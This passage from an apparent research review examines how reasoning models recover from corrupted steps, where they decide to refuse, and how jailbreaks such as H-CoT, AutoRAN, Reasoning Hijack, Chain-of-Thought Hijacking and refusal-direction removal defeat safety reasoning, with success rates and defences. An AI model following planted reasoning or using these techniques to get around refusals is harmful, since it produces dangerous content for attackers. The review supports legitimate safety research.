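A benchmark from the same paper uses more natural errors. It pairs 53 questions with wrong first steps written by a small model, which average 1,355 tokens. When given these steps, most of the eight models tested scored between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points lower than when given only the question, a loss of roughly two to six questions. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did no worse. These drops probably overstate the harm of an ordinary bad start, because Liao and colleagues kept only first steps from which neither of two test models recovered.

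Part of the effect of position may come from how much undamaged reasoning remains. When someone damages a trace at the 90% point, the model can still consult most of the solution and often the answer. At the 10% point, it has little besides the problem and the damaged text.

### Recognizing a bad thought and recovering from it

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues found that reasoning models could identify unhelpful thoughts when asked to judge them, but often failed to recover when the researchers injected the same thoughts into the models' reasoning. Larger models were sometimes worse at recovering than smaller ones.

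Results on finding errors fit the first half of this. Von Recum and colleagues gave models finished traces and asked them to locate the first mistake. QwQ-32B was right on 90% of traces about multi-step arithmetic, compared with 44% for GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model. On traces about sorting words, QwQ-32B was right on only 53%.

A model asked to judge a passage scrutinizes it. When the same passage is part of the model's reasoning, the model is likely to treat it as correct and continue from it unless something prompts a check.

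The finding about larger models seems to conflict with the benefits of size in the other experiments. Von Recum and colleagues note that the injected thoughts didn't come from the model's own trace, which makes the test resemble a prompt attack. In their own experiments, by contrast, even damage at the 10% point left some of the model's original work in place. Size didn't always help there either, since an unrelated opening was particularly disruptive for EXAONE-Deep-32B, one of their largest models. A larger model is generally better at catching a wrong calculation, but it may still follow a fluent train of thought about something else.

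### Redundancy

Nikankin and colleagues found that a classifier can read from a model's activations which steps are important, but that altering such a step had no meaningful effect on how often the model answered correctly in the vast majority of cases. They altered one step at a time and left the rest of the trace intact. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or substituted the average activations that the same step produced in other traces.

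They attribute this to redundancy, which one of their example traces illustrates. Chandler wants a $500 bicycle, has $100 and earns $16 a week. The model works out that 16 × 25 is 400, so he needs 25 weeks. It then checks the division by splitting 400 into 160 and 240, gets 25 again, and repeats the calculation in a recap, so deleting any one of these passages leaves the others.

The classifier and deletion results are consistent because the label "important" comes from a shortened trace. It marks a step the model still needed once most other steps were gone. In the full trace, those other steps remain and can often supply the same information.

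There also seems to be more than one way to shorten a trace. When the researchers tried deletions in random order, 22% to 33% of the reasoning remained, only slightly more than when they used the model's internals to choose the order. For one model on one set of problems, the random order left less. A step that is essential in one shortened version may therefore be unnecessary in another.

### One flagged step, a neighbor and a random step

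In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked instead for steps that should not matter. After each step, they used the model's internal state to estimate the probability it already assigned to the correct answer. They flagged a step if this probability hardly changed during it and the internal estimate did not match the written text on whether the model had reached the answer. They interpret such steps as text the model keeps writing after it has settled on an answer.

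In 1,733 traces, the researchers replaced the text of one flagged step with text of the same length from a flagged step in another trace. For comparison, they did the same to a step at most two places away from the flagged one and to a random unflagged step. They left the rest of the trace unchanged, and the model then gave a short answer. Damaging the flagged step lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, compared with 2.0 points for the nearby step and 2.1 for the random step.

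So the flagged steps did matter less than others. But the differences are under two points and only just statistically significant, and random steps didn't matter much either. The test also doesn't compare important steps with ordinary ones, because the researchers selected steps for their apparent lack of effect.

The average also covers large differences between tasks. Corrupting the flagged step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems whose steps depend closely on one another, but raised it by 9.7 points on a task about tracking shuffled objects. Results also varied by task in a related test, in which Li and colleagues cut traces at a flagged step or at a nearby one and had the model answer immediately. On a set of logical deduction puzzles, accuracy was 8 points higher when the cut was at the flagged step, which suggests that the model had little left to work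 out. On competition mathematics, there was no difference.

### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use the term decorative for a step that looks useful but has almost no effect on the answer. To find such steps, they slightly change the numbers in a step and see how far the model's confidence in its eventual answer moves. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. If s is the step, C the earlier steps and y the answer at the end of the full trace, and a prime marks a version with changed numbers, the score is

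score(s) = ½ ( |p(y | C, s) − p(y | C, s′)| + |p(y | C′, s) − p(y | C′, s′)| )

For example, suppose that changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they aren't. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.30, which is 0.16. The first drop alone would make the step look superfluous, but the second shows that the step can support the answer when the earlier steps are damaged, so the score partly accounts for redundancy.

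Even so, many steps score close to zero. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps of Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those of Qwen3.6-35B. Only 6.4% of the steps of a small DeepSeek model on harder problems scored above 0.3. Some of the decorative steps were checks, and a model can express doubt without recovering from its error. In one case, the numbers before a check were wrong and the check was right, but the model did not use the check and gave the wrong answer.

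The best evidence that damage to important steps does more harm comes from a pruning experiment in the same paper. The researchers ranked all the steps in traces from Nemotron3-Super-120B, removed a share of them and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-ranked steps, but the model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-ranked half.

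This experiment removed many steps at once, including those that could have made up for a single deletion, so it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with one well-chosen change. The score also depends on changed numbers, so it may miss the importance of a sentence that sets out a plan.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a model's use of a step doesn't depend entirely on the step's wording. They computed a direction in the activations that distinguishes high-scoring from low-scoring steps. Adding this direction to a step's activations could make the model follow an error it had previously ignored, and subtracting it could make the model disregard an error that had misled it.

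### What the model can do after the damage

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from what happens after the damaged step.

Zhao and colleagues calculate their score by making the model answer immediately, so it has no chance to notice a problem, and the most recent numbers strongly influence its answer. This may be why later steps scored higher on average in their study, while von Recum and colleagues found early damage more harmful. *Thought Anchors* reports a similar difference between the results of forced answers and resampling.

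Some tests, including the single-step changes by Nikankin and colleagues and the test on 1,733 traces, damage a step but leave the rest of the trace in place. A model wrote the later steps after reading the undamaged version, so they may repeat the lost information or state the answer outright. Such a test can therefore make even a decisive step look harmless.

In a third situation, an attacker interferes while the model is running, and the model writes the later text with the damage in its context. The experiments by von Recum, Liao and their colleagues come closest to this. In them, a capable model with room to continue usually repaired a local error, but a small model, or one that started from a nearly complete wrong solution, often did not.

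None of these studies uses resampling to identify important steps, damages one of them and a comparable unmarked step, and then lets the model continue reasoning. Macar and colleagues came close by comparing sentences inserted at important and random positions, but they used a blackmail scenario and found similar effects at both. It is therefore still unproven that, on ordinary tasks, a single important step is a better target than its neighbors. An attack is more likely to succeed when the trace contains no other route to the answer or when the model has stopped checking its work.

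## Where a reasoning model decides to refuse

On a borderline request, a model may refuse in one reasoning trace and comply in another, and a single early sentence can determine which. A model can often recalculate a number it loses in a mathematics problem, but no calculation later in the trace will restore a lost refusal.

A reasoning model could decide whether to refuse before it begins its reasoning trace, while it is writing the trace, or when it moves on to the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues designed an experiment to find out which.

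### How much depends on the trace

The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five public test sets. For their first comparison, they added 500 more borderline prompts because some models refused almost all of the others. Four open-weight models each wrote five reasoning traces per prompt and five answers per trace, giving up to 25 answers per prompt from each model. A judge model scored each answer for compliance without seeing the trace. Refusals scored 0, and other answers scored up to 1 depending on how specific and convincing they were.

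The researchers then compared how much scores varied across all answers to a prompt with how much they varied among answers that shared a trace. Suppose a model writes two traces for one prompt, and every answer scores 0 after the first trace and 1 after the second. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all the answers but zero within each trace, so the choice of trace accounts for all the variation. If each trace instead led to an even mix of zeros and ones, the standard deviation would be 0.5 both overall and within each trace, and the choice of trace would make no difference.

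| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, same prompt | Standard deviation, same prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace reduced the variation in all four models. Part of the reduction is a sampling effect, because five answers tend to vary less than 25. If a model complied at random one time in ten, whatever its trace, the standard deviation would average about 0.17 over five answers and 0.28 over 25. The first three rows therefore somewhat overstate the trace's influence, but the sampling effect is far too small to explain the result for gpt-oss-20b.

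The influence is clear in individual prompts. For example, the Llama-based model wrote five reasoning traces for a request about identity theft, and the researchers sampled ten answers from each. All ten answers complied fully for two of the traces, and all ten refused for the other three.

A model may work out its refusal during its reasoning and still reach the same conclusion in every trace, so a small standard deviation in the third column doesn't show that it decided before it began reasoning.

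### The first sentence

To find where in the trace the decision occurs, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten continuations after each sentence. For each model, they drew 32 prompts from those whose answers had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 overall but no more than 0.03 within a trace. Because they selected prompts on which the trace clearly determined the outcome, the experiment can show where in the trace the decision occurs, but not how often the trace determines the outcome.

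In the Llama-based model, the variation fell sharply over the first few sentences and often disappeared after the first one. So the researchers took opening sentences from its traces and had the model complete a new trace from each one 15 times. For the identity theft request, two nearly identical openings produced mean compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In the opening that scored 0.98, the model wrote as if it were trying to work out the question for itself, while in the other it mentioned that someone was asking. Openings for several other prompts showed a similar pattern, with some scores in between.

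The same two sentences scored 1.00 and 0.13 in the Qwen-based DeepSeek model. Both models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that their developers trained them to imitate that larger model's outputs. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both learned the association from DeepSeek-R1. They didn't test the sentences on DeepSeek-R1 itself, or try openings from the Qwen-based model on the Llama-based one.

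With such a transfer, a sentence that an attacker found on one model might also work on related models. But these two models were easy targets, since they already complied with much of what the researchers asked.

In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually over the trace. This may be because OpenAI trained the model to reason about written safety rules, whereas DeepSeek documents no safety training for the distilled models. But gpt-oss-20b is also more than twice as large, which could explain the difference too. Gradual settling does not protect a model from someone who replaces a whole passage, as Struppek and colleagues did with the safety assessment of the larger gpt-oss-120b.

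### The refusal cliff

Other evidence points to the end of the trace. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates the probability that the model will refuse. If h is the list of activations at one token, the probe computes

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples, using the activations at the last token of each. It classified more than 95% of unseen examples correctly. They then applied it to every token from the start of the request to the end of the reasoning.

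In poorly aligned models, the score rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned ones. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, where the model closes its reasoning and turns to the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. In well-aligned models, the score fell little or not at all at that point, and sometimes rose.

The closing tokens are almost the same in every trace, so the drop must come from information the model brings in from earlier text. Yin and colleagues measured each attention head's contribution at those tokens and found a few that lowered the score. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%.

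Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop in the refusal signal and made refusals more common. In the experiment by Struppek and colleagues, an empty reasoning stage helped the attacker, but they also wrote the beginning of the answer and were attacking a model that normally uses its reasoning to reject harmful requests. Less reasoning may be safer in a model whose refusal signal collapses when it finishes reasoning.

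### Early by one measure, late by another

A third result puts the decision before the first sentence. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the activations at the first token of the trace in four open-weight models. The probes separated eventual refusals from eventual compliance with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. This figure is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen case of compliance, so guessing would give 0.5. The first word alone barely helped predict the outcome. After the first 20% of the trace, the outcome rarely changed, which led the researchers to doubt that these models deliberate much about safety.

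These findings are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues because the two groups made different comparisons. Suppose a model makes the same decision in every trace for each of 90 requests out of 100, while its decision on each of the other 10 varies from trace to trace. A probe that compares requests could be right about all 90 before the model has written a sentence. But if all the traces for one of the other 10 start with the same word, the probe could not predict at that point which ones will end in a refusal, because their activations are still identical. Resampling can still find the sentence in each of those traces that determines whether the model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately selected prompts like these 10.

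The results also depend on where in the reasoning trace researchers read the activations. Ri and colleagues found that refusals and compliance were easy to tell apart at the first token, harder in the middle, and easier again at the end. Someone who examined only the middle might conclude that the model had not yet decided.

Recognizing that a request is harmful is also different from refusing it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined this in a medical model. While the model was reading, signs of concern about safety appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused, for six harmful requests it answered anyway, and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of refusal appeared mainly after it began to write. The samples are small, but *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar separation in models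 after further training on harmless data.

The data that Yin and colleagues used to train their probe makes the refusal cliff harder to interpret. The refusals in it all responded to harmful requests, while the ordinary answers came from general conversations, so the probe could have learned to detect harmful content instead of an intention to refuse. If so, the high score during the reasoning may show only that the model recognized the harm, not that it was about to refuse. The experiment with attention heads is stronger evidence that something at the end suppresses refusals, because disabling those heads changed the answers.

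### The refusal direction

Probes of this kind build on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), a study of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. To find the refusal direction, researchers average a model's activations on harmful requests, average them on harmless requests, and subtract:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Removing the refusal direction r means subtracting the part of each token's activations that lies along r. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but in an example with only two, (3, 4), and r along the first axis, the result would be (0, 4). In all 13 models, removing r disabled refusal with little effect on other abilities, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

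Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the method works less well in reasoning models. They computed one direction from the tokens at the end of the prompt and another from the tokens of the reasoning trace. The two directions were not very similar, which suggests that more than one direction contributes to refusal. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, mean compliance after a direction was removed ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, depending on the model and the direction.

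Removal also lowered the models' scores on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, typically by 5% to 30% of the original value. When the removed direction came from the prompt, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish about 40% of its traces on the 24 prompts.

Still, on 487 prompts set aside for testing, refusal rates fell from between 30% and 93%, depending on the model, to about 10% or less.

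Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, offer an explanation for the weaker effect. They gave 100 harmful requests to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which normally refused all of them. They then steered the model by shifting its activations away from refusal as it generated text, and varied what happened to the reasoning trace.

| Trace available when the model answers | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
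|---|---|---|
| Original trace, ending in refusal | Yes | 39–43% |
| No trace | Yes | 70% |
| New trace, written under steering | Yes | 94% |
| New trace, written under steering | No | 48% |

The original trace contained the model's reasons to refuse, so steering had a weaker effect with the trace in place than without it. The last row shows the opposite effect. With a trace written under steering, the model complied with almost half the requests even after the researchers had switched the steering off. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on both the activations and the text of the trace. They tested only one model and didn't check which sentences in the trace made the difference.

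Carrying a refusal in both the activations and the trace adds little protection against an attacker who controls the activations from the start, as the third row shows. The model generates its trace from its activations, so the same intervention also produces a compliant trace.

### The blueprint argument

In *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement*, Cahyono (2026) argues that any finding that locates a specific safety mechanism is "in principle, also a blueprint for disabling it," and presents an attack to support this argument.

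The attack uses the refusal direction to estimate which words in a harmful request contribute most to the model's refusal signal. It replaces those words, checks whether the signal has fallen, and repeats the process a few times. The attacker doesn't alter the model but needs access to its internals to measure the signal.

Cahyono tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all of which refused every unmodified request. The attack succeeded on 80% to 93% of a standard set of 100 requests, depending on the model. A comparison method that replaced words at random succeeded on 44% to 90%. The attack improved most on random replacement with Qwen3-8B (85% compared with 47%) and a distilled DeepSeek model (80% compared with 44%). Requests written to defeat the open models also worked on GPT-4o-mini, whose internals Cahyono could not see, an average of 35.5% of the time.

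These results support the argument less than they appear to. Before using the refusal direction, the guided attack has another language model rephrase the request in less explicit terms. Cahyono does not describe a rephrasing step for the random method. Without rephrasing, the guided attack did worse than random replacement in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and test set. On Llama-3-8B, for example, it succeeded on 54% of the 100 requests, against 55% for random replacement. The refusal direction may add a good deal once a request has been rephrased, but a fair test would also rephrase the requests for the random method.

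The way people have used the direction itself is better evidence for the argument. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a growing range of automated tools for removing refusal from open-weight models. Attackers could already train the safety out of these models before 2024, as Qi and colleagues did, but the 2024 finding made removing refusal easy and routine.

Defenders can also use knowledge of where a model decides to refuse. From about 40,000 safety training examples, Yin and colleagues picked the 700 on which the refusal score fell most between the reasoning and the answer. Training on these alone cut the rate of harmful answers to direct requests from about 32% to 5% in one distilled DeepSeek model and from 31% to 3% in another. Both models' scores on two tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than about one percentage point.

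### Spreading the mechanism and disclosing it responsibly

Cahyono recommends spreading refusal over several layers and directions, so that attackers have no single point to target, and training it on a wider range of languages and phrasings. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to spread refusal over several directions. The developers find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. They then find the direction the model now relies on, block both, and train again. After several rounds, the model should have several directions that can each trigger a refusal alone.

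*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reviews several related defences, including one that spreads the refusal signal across more of the response. With that defence, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in unprotected models. Training Llama-3-8B to withstand this removal cut the attack's success rate from 53% to 10%.

Both results come from attacks that look for a refusal direction, and the same paper warns that defences against this search may become less useful if attackers find another way to remove refusal. Attackers can also edit more layers. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) found that refusal involves more of the network in many newer models than in those of 2024, but edits across a wide range of layers still removed much of it from the most susceptible newer models.

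The other reply concerns publication. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that a published analysis of a refusal mechanism can help attackers avoid triggering it. They recommend that researchers weigh the potential harm before publishing, withhold details when necessary, and work with developers to fix a weakness before disclosing it. They also recommend that developers combine several independent kinds of safeguard and test them against attackers who know exactly how the safeguards work.

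Barez and colleagues don't think the risk justifies restricting the research itself. Open publication lets others check the findings and discover failures that a developer might miss, and defences against removing the refusal direction exist because researchers could study the attack. But delaying publication until there is a fix works best for models that a company hosts and can update. People who have already downloaded a model's weights can keep using the vulnerable version, and most of what researchers know about the refusal direction comes from models with downloadable weights.

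## Attacks on safety reasoning in chat

An attacker who can only chat with a model can interfere with the reasoning that would lead it to refuse, even though they can't remove its refusal direction. Researchers have replaced that reasoning with their own text, diluted it with a long unrelated task, and made models skip it. Most of the very high success rates come from tests on 2025 models and are now out of date. Few tests cover 2026 models, and the results are more mixed.

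### Replacing the reasoning

*H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's reasoning about a sensitive request into a justification phase, in which the model considers whether its rules allow the request, and an execution phase, in which it works out what to write. If the model decides to refuse during the justification phase, it usually doesn't reach the execution phase.

The researchers first tried to change the verdict of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They rewrote its justification to approve the request and put the rewritten text in the user message, but o1 still refused consistently. They then left out the justification and supplied only imitation execution reasoning, written as if the model were already working on the answer, and o1 usually carried on with the task.

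The imitation followed the style of the reasoning o1 displayed when answering harmless questions on related topics. The attacker therefore needed chat access and a visible reasoning trace, but did not have to measure which sentences mattered.

Kuo and colleagues tested the attack in early 2025 on 50 requests for criminal methods, which they presented as training material for police officers, other professionals and students. They counted evasive answers, such as advice on preventing the crime, as failures.

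| Model | Success with the plain request | Success with H-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall in refusals from 98% to below 2%, describes the most extreme cases. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini already complied with most of the plain requests, so there were few refusals for the attack to remove. The tested version of o3-mini displayed no reasoning, and the researchers attacked it with the text they had made for o1. An attacker can therefore sometimes do without the target's own reasoning trace if a related model shows one.

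Kuo and colleagues suggest that a claim about policy prompts o1 to compare the request with its policy, while a half-finished solution does not. They offer this as an analogy, not a proof, and give no success rate for the version that failed. Where the text appears probably matters too. Struppek and colleagues prefilled a false safety verdict into gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, and the model usually complied. In a user message, the same kind of claim is only the user's assertion. The two experiments used different models, though, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini complied even when the justification was kept.

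Later studies got very different results with H-CoT. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 60% to 66% on three commercial models but only 11% on a fourth, Claude 4 Sonnet. *Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports 5% to 21% on gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test set. Chen, Han and colleagues had a separate, uncensored model write the imitation reasoning, whereas Kuo and colleagues had copied the style of o1 itself. This may explain part of the gap, since Macar and colleagues found in their blackmail experiment that text a model could have written itself had more influence than text from elsewhere. The target models also differ, since OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about safety rules.

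### Automating the replacement

Kuo and colleagues wrote the harmless questions for H-CoT by hand. *AutoRAN* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole attack with a small Qwen model modified not to refuse. The small model writes rough execution reasoning for the harmful request and works it into a cover story, such as an educational project. If the target refuses, the small model uses the refusal and any displayed reasoning to revise the message and answer the objections. Each attempt starts a new conversation, up to a limit of ten.

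When the small model also served as the judge, the attack succeeded on all 154 requests against o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The success rate was 88% to 100% with GPT-4o as the judge and 62% to 96% with Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text. The rates differ partly because the attack tends to produce structured outlines, which some judges don't count as a completed task. Almost every attack on o3 worked on the first attempt.

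Liang and colleagues also hid the targets' reasoning from the attacking model. The success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell by only two to six percentage points, and the attack needed slightly more attempts. Seeing the reasoning helped with the hardest requests, but most attacks succeeded before the attacking model had any refusal to learn from.

To show that the attack changes the reasoning itself, the researchers measured how likely Qwen3-8B was to begin its trace with each of two openings. The model had written one, which considered safety, in response to the plain request, and the other, which started on the task, in response to the attack. Under the attack, the typical probability per token fell from about 0.43 to 0.08 for the safety opening and rose from about 0.02 to 0.41 for the task opening. The test is partly circular, because a model usually assigns a high probability to text it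 wrote in response to the same prompt. It still confirms that the change starts in the first 48 tokens of the trace, before the model has considered whether to refuse.

Other researchers measured lower success rates than the near-perfect ones. Zhao and colleagues measured 69% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47% on o4-mini and 5% on Claude 4 Sonnet, and Chen and colleagues measured around 30% on the gpt-oss models. Success also depends heavily on the cover story. After Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on attacks with four kinds of cover story, those attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, but attacks with four new kinds still succeeded 86% to 92% of the time.

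### Planting a plan

In H-CoT and AutoRAN, the target still writes its own trace after reading the attacker's text. An attack that Chen and colleagues call Reasoning Hijack tries to supply the reasoning for it. The user message contains a detailed plan for the harmful answer, enclosed in the markers that normally surround the model's reasoning. The attacker needs to know the format of those markers and have either a service that accepts them or a copy of the model. The attack doesn't require a trace from the target or access to its weights.

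On a commercial service that hosts open-weight models, the attack succeeded for 88% to 92% of requests to gpt-oss-20b and 94% to 97% of requests to gpt-oss-120b. When Chen and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware, both refused almost every plain request.

The planted plan also produced more harmful answers than an attack that only skips the reasoning, raising gpt-oss-20b's average harm score on one set of requests from 58 to 73 out of 100. The plan can specify what the answer should contain, so the attacker benefits from a reasoning stage without its safety check.

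Filtering out the markers barely helped, and the attack still succeeded on 85.3% of one set of requests. Text that reads like reasoning can be enough for the attack to succeed, even when it appears where reasoning doesn't belong.

Two further experiments indicate that the planted text caused the compliance. In the first, the researchers ran gpt-oss-20b on the same prompts with reasoning that led to compliance and with reasoning that led to refusal. They then copied the activations from the refusing reasoning into the complying run, and the outcome changed for all 50 prompts. In the second, planted reasoning steered the model's conclusion on 80% of a set of factual questions unrelated to safety. The weakness therefore extends beyond safety, and planted conclusions can override answers a model would otherwise have got right.

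### Learning the replacement

In *BRAINWASHEDLLM*, Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav (2026) trained a small source model, Qwen3-8B, to write the replacement. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning about harmful requests scored well when it contained no refusals or safety warnings and was neither very short nor very long. The score depended only on the source model's reasoning, so the researchers never queried the target model while building the attack.

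The researchers then placed the finished traces at the start of a larger model's reasoning, and the larger model continued from there. This is prefill, so the attacker must be able to write in the model's turn. The researchers exclude models that hide their reasoning from users, such as OpenAI's o-series.

They sampled five continuations per request and counted a success if two judge models agreed that at least one was harmful.

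| Target | Plain request | Learned trace | H-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 20% | 88% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 48% | 90% | 98% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 22% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24% | 74% | 90% |

H-CoT matched or beat the learned traces on every model, but the researchers tested it on a different set of requests, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others. The learned traces don't require the attacker to interact with the target beforehand, which would be an advantage if the provider limited or monitored queries.

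The training's contribution is less clear. The plain request is a weak comparison because Struppek and colleagues showed that simple handwritten prefills already defeat many open-weight models. A fair test would put a handwritten prefill, or a trace from a model with its refusals removed, in the same position. Without that test, the result shows that traces transfer from a small model to larger ones, but not that learned traces work better than simpler text.

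### Diluting the reasoning

An attacker can also give the model a great deal of other reasoning to do, without altering its safety reasoning directly. In Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, the user message contains a long, harmless puzzle, with the harmful request tied to its final part. The model works through the puzzle, often for more than five minutes, before it reaches the request. A second model builds the puzzle and revises it based on whether the target refused and how long it reasoned. The attacker needs only chat access and some indication of the reasoning's length, not its content.

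Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. H-CoT and AutoRAN had reached only 11% and 5% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

The idea came from a pilot experiment with s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. The model complied with 27% of 100 harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The last condition changed the prompt as well as the length, so some of the increase could come from the new instructions.

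A second experiment controlled for this. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B a puzzle followed by a request and kept its full puzzle reasoning of 47,000 tokens. They then removed text from the middle to make shorter versions, down to 1,000 tokens, so that the puzzle and the request stayed the same and only the length of the reasoning changed. At the end of each version, they measured

R = h · v

where h is the list of activations at the last token and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If h were (3, 4) and v pointed along the first axis, R would be 3. A longer trace that changed h to (1, 4) would lower R to 1.

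For harmful requests, R fell as the reasoning grew longer, mostly in the later layers of the network, but it barely changed for harmless ones. The researchers found the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b over a narrower range of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They call the effect refusal dilution.

This is good evidence that length weakens the signal, but the experiment measures R at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model has written anything about the harmful request. The signal could recover once the model turns to the request, and the researchers don't report how often the model refused at each length.

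For each trace length, they also measured the ratio of the model's attention on the harmful part of the prompt to its attention on the puzzle part. The ratio fell from 0.190 at 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 at 4,000, a drop of about one-sixth. They then identified attention heads where the ratio fell most consistently as the trace grew. Switching off six of these heads weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six random ones, so these heads seem to help produce it.

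Dilution probably isn't the whole explanation. On GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 72% of 50 requests at the minimal reasoning setting, 76% at the low setting and 68% at the high one. If the attack needed long reasoning, the minimal setting should have protected the model, though Zhao and colleagues point out that the setting and the visible length of the reasoning are different things. The puzzle also disguises the request by turning it into abstract categories, and the attacking model keeps revising until something works. Either could defeat a model that reasons only briefly. To separate these effects, researchers would have to test the same disguised request with a short puzzle and a long one.

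### Skipping the reasoning

Struppek and colleagues showed that an attacker can use prefill to suppress all reasoning by closing the reasoning stage and beginning the answer. Chen and colleagues achieved something similar through the user message. In their attack, Enforced Stage Transition, the message contains markers and a short passage that imitates a completed reasoning stage in which the model found nothing wrong. The model then often goes straight to the answer. As with Reasoning Hijack, the attacker has to know the markers but doesn't need a trace.

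Through the commercial service, the attack, which skips the model's reasoning, succeeded on 57% to 70% of requests against gpt-oss-20b and on 88% to 96% against the larger gpt-oss-120b. It worked far less well on some other models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, had an average harm score of 4 out of 100 or less on all five test sets, because it often refused even without reasoning.

In some models, the reasoning provides no protection. In the pilot experiment on s1-32B, cutting the reasoning short nearly halved compliance with harmful requests, so making that model skip its reasoning would hinder an attack. In gpt-oss, however, most of the protection seems to come from the reasoning. When the reasoning was skipped, the model usually answered even a harmful request reworded to resemble a harmless figure of speech.

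Chen and colleagues then tested whether the attack needs the markers. Using the weights of gpt-oss-20b, they searched for strings that, when added to a request, made the model begin its reply with the final-answer marker. The strings they found contained no markers, yet the attack succeeded on 67% to 75% of requests. The answers were less harmful, with average scores of 23 to 38 out of 100. During training, the model therefore learned a tendency to move on to the answer, and text without markers can trigger it.

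This limits what filters can do. When the researchers removed the markers from user messages or broke them into ordinary characters, the success rate of Enforced Stage Transition fell to nearly zero, but a version of the attack without markers succeeded 38% to 50% of the time. The researchers also tried rejecting every reply that lacked a complete reasoning stage. This affected Reasoning Hijack the most, but the attack still succeeded 54.2% of the time.

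### What the attackers had to know

None of these attacks relied on resampling or any other measurement of which sentences decide the outcome.

| Attack | Position of the attacker's text | Needed to see a trace | Needed to measure decisive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-CoT | User message | Yes, from the target or a related model | No |
| AutoRAN | User message | No, though it helped slightly | No |
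| Reasoning Hijack | User message, usually with markers | No, only the format | No |
| Learned traces | Prefill at the start of the reasoning | No | No |
| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | User message | Only its length | No |
| Enforced Stage Transition | User message, with markers | No, only the format | No |
| Search for strings that skip reasoning | User message | No | No, but it measured the probability of the answer marker |

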